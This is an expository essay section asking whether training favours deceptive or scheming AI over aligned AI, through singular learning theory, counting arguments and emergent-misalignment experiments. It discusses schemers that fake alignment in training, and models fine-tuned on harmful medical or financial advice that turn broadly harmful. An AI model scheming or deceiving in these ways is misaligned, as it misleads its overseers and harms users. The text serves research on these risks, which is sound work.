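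The deceptive reasoning must also work every time. If it fails on one training example in a million, adding 1 nat of loss each time, the aligned network overtakes the deceptive one near n = 290 million, even though the aligned network's λ is 15 higher. Hubinger noted that a preference for fast computation would count against deception, because the deceptive network has to do extra reasoning. λ doesn't include this preference because it ignores computation time.

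Finally, the argument assumes that training selects the simplest solution that fits the data, which is its weakest step when applied to gradient descent. Grokking networks memorize first because memorization is faster to learn, even when the general rule is more efficient. If a network learns to be helpful before it can plan a deception, and its loss is already close to the minimum, there is little gradient to move it to a simpler solution elsewhere in parameter space.

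Joe Carlsmith examined these arguments in *Scheming AIs* in 2023. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme. He expected the difference in complexity between the two kinds of goal to be small, since a capable model would already have the concepts that either kind needs. Even a small difference would be decisive for a Bayesian learner. The factor of 10³⁰ in the earlier example came from a difference of only 5 in λ, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network. It is unknown whether such a difference affects gradient descent.

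### Counting goals

Carlsmith gave more weight to a looser argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to do well in training as a schemer, so without further information we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. A stricter version would give equal weight to every goal that fits the training data and conclude that most of the resulting systems are schemers.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on other inputs than succeed. In the modular addition task, for example, the network trains on about 3,800 of the 12,769 pairs. The number of answer tables that agree with those pairs has more than 18,000 digits. Only one table is right for every pair, yet trained networks find it.

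This is a good objection to giving every function equal weight. Hubinger answered that one should count programs instead, which gives simple functions more weight because more programs compute them. That avoids the objection, but it turns the counting argument back into a simplicity argument that depends on the same unmeasured quantities.

The free energy formula also limits how much the number of possible goals can matter by itself. If N separate regions of parameter space have the same free energy, their combined free energy is lower by log N. A million distinct deceptive goals would therefore lower the free energy by 13.8 nats, which a rise of 1 in λ cancels at n = 1 million. A large variety of goals matters more if it comes from free directions, because these lower λ itself, but the simplicity argument already includes that advantage, so one shouldn't count it twice.

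Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate goal that training could replace without changing the rest of the network. Its behaviour may come from many tendencies that apply in different contexts. If so, the comparison between 40 directions and 10 doesn't correspond to anything in the weights. The theory can't settle this dispute, because it takes the candidate solutions as given.

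### Is a low λ the right kind of simplicity?

Hubinger's argument concerns description length, while λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. Skalse (2023) showed in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the two can conflict. His example is a 15-parameter model that represents polynomials up to degree four. It meets the conditions of singular learning theory, but its parameters are arranged so that the theory favours a polynomial that most people would find less plausible. Skalse concluded that the theory can't explain how networks generalize without further assumptions about which functions their parameters produce.

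In his reply, Murfet accepted the example and distinguished two quantities. The length of the shortest program measures how much information it takes to specify a function from nothing, while λ measures how much more it takes to make a nearly correct parameter more accurate. He also corrected a common reading of λ as the size of the region around a solution, since that size affects only the constant term of the free energy.

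Patrick Forré, of the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ is calculated from the map between parameters and functions, so the theory already depends on that map. This is correct, but it doesn't answer Skalse's main point, because the theory applies to any such map and doesn't explain why a neural network's map should make sensible functions simple. Murfet agreed that this was unsolved. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize, but not why neural networks do so on natural data.

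The two sides disagreed less than the title suggests. Skalse called his own example pathological and thought that a low λ almost certainly correlates with ordinary simplicity in neural networks. Such a rough correlation could be enough to compare a rule with a lookup table. It is much less useful for comparing an aligned and a deceptive version of the same network, because the two would share nearly all their knowledge and skills and differ only in a small part.

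Skalse preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, takes this approach and asks how probable a function is when a network's weights are random. For networks with simple binary inputs and outputs, he finds that the probability is at most about

2^(−aK)

where K measures the function's complexity in bits and a depends on how widely the starting weights vary. If a = 1, ten more bits of complexity lower this limit by a factor of about 1,000. Larger starting weights can bring a below 1, and at a = 0.5 the factor is only 32. For wide networks, Mingard reports that ordinary training approximates Bayesian inference with this prior, though the approximation breaks down once a network learns new features.

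This kind of simplicity leads to a different forecast. If two dispositions fit the data equally well and one occupies 1,000 times as much of the prior, its advantage stays at a factor of 1,000 as data accumulate, whereas an advantage in λ keeps growing. A forecast based on the wrong measure could therefore be right for a small dataset and wrong for a large one.

### Programs and readable mechanisms

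Murfet and Troiani show how λ depends on the way a program is built. They study programs for a Turing machine that occasionally misreads its own instructions. One program checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, and they run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. There are 30 possible single-instruction errors, and 24 of them never change the answer. The loss has nonzero curvature in only four of the 30 corresponding directions. If only the 24 errors that leave the answer unchanged are possible, λ is at most 6, whereas a quadratic loss in 24 directions would give 12.

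Here a program is simple because it tolerates errors. A network that pursued a goal through several redundant mechanisms could therefore have a lower λ than one with a shorter description but no redundancy. Redundancy adds the same tolerance whether or not the goal is the intended one.

Two networks could also behave identically in every situation and still differ in λ, just as two programs can compute the same function but differ in complexity. A change in the LLC therefore doesn't necessarily mean a change in disposition.

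The result also depends on the machine that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine with a built-in lookup table that recognizes part of a program, skips it and returns the answer. Errors in the skipped part no longer matter, so the structure of that part doesn't affect the geometry. The length of the shortest program changes by no more than a fixed amount from one universal machine to another, but they know of no similar guarantee for λ. The λ of a disposition may likewise depend on what a network learned earlier. For example, a disposition to act on the developers' wishes could have a lower λ in a model that already represents those wishes well than in one that doesn't.

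Even if λ favours an unintended goal, researchers could still notice the goal if low-λ solutions were easy to read from the weights. Levine asks whether they are in a small network that adds modulo an odd number p. Each hidden unit looks up a value for each of the two inputs, adds the values and squares the sum. The network can add perfectly if each active unit uses waves of a single frequency, a mechanism much like the one Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer. The problem is to prove or refute that, near such a solution, every exact solution with the lowest λ has this readable form. The first interesting case, p = 5 with nine hidden units, has only 135 parameters and is still open.

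A counterexample would show that a solution can be simple in the theory's sense without being readable. A proof would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that a low-λ mechanism for choosing actions is readable, because addition has only one right answer on the full set of inputs. Levine also stresses that nothing in the theory ensures that the selected solution is the intended one.

### General and narrow misalignment

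Experiments on emergent misalignment offer a more direct comparison of two dispositions. In this effect, a language model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area begins to give harmful answers in unrelated areas too. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) notes that a survey of experts, conducted before the effect was published, showed that it was highly unexpected. The paper's own datasets include bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

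A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful answers only about medicine or to give harmful answers in general. Both dispositions fit the fine-tuning data, which cover only medicine. The general one might be simpler because it doesn't need a condition that limits it to medicine, in which case the tradeoff favours it.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tested a related idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They could make a model learn the narrow disposition by penalizing changes in its answers on other subjects. But the general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a given size of weight change. It was also more stable, since its loss rose less when they disturbed the weights.

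Both results are consistent with general misalignment being the simpler solution, but neither is a measurement of λ. A prior that penalizes large weights would favor efficient solutions, but only through the constant term. Stability is closer to λ, since a solution with many free directions should tolerate perturbation, but the effect of a perturbation of a given size can depend on curvature instead of λ. The penalty that produced the narrow disposition works much like adding training examples on which two rules disagree.

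*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea of a single general misaligned disposition. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same direction of misalignment in their internal activity. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets with a similar format. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned.

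Li and colleagues rewrote advice and chat datasets as code, and insecure code as requests for advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average across these changes, even though the content stayed the same. If every harmful dataset led to the same simple solution, we would expect misalignment to depend less on format. The evidence isn't decisive, because a direction in a model's activity doesn't determine the λ of the solution that produces it, and changing the format also changes the loss of each candidate solution.

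Li and colleagues also came close to making a forecast. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts was from the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for each model's best layer. Both choices make the correlation look stronger than it would be for single prompts at a layer chosen in advance. For three of the four datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which could account for part of the effect.

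This method predicts where a disposition will be strongest once a developer has chosen data that can produce it. It doesn't predict which of several dispositions will appear as ordinary training continues, and it uses no estimate of complexity. Elliott and colleagues came closer to answering that question with the mouse-and-cheese agents by estimating the LLC of policies with different goals, but the estimates were too noisy to rank the two goals on data that didn't distinguish between them.
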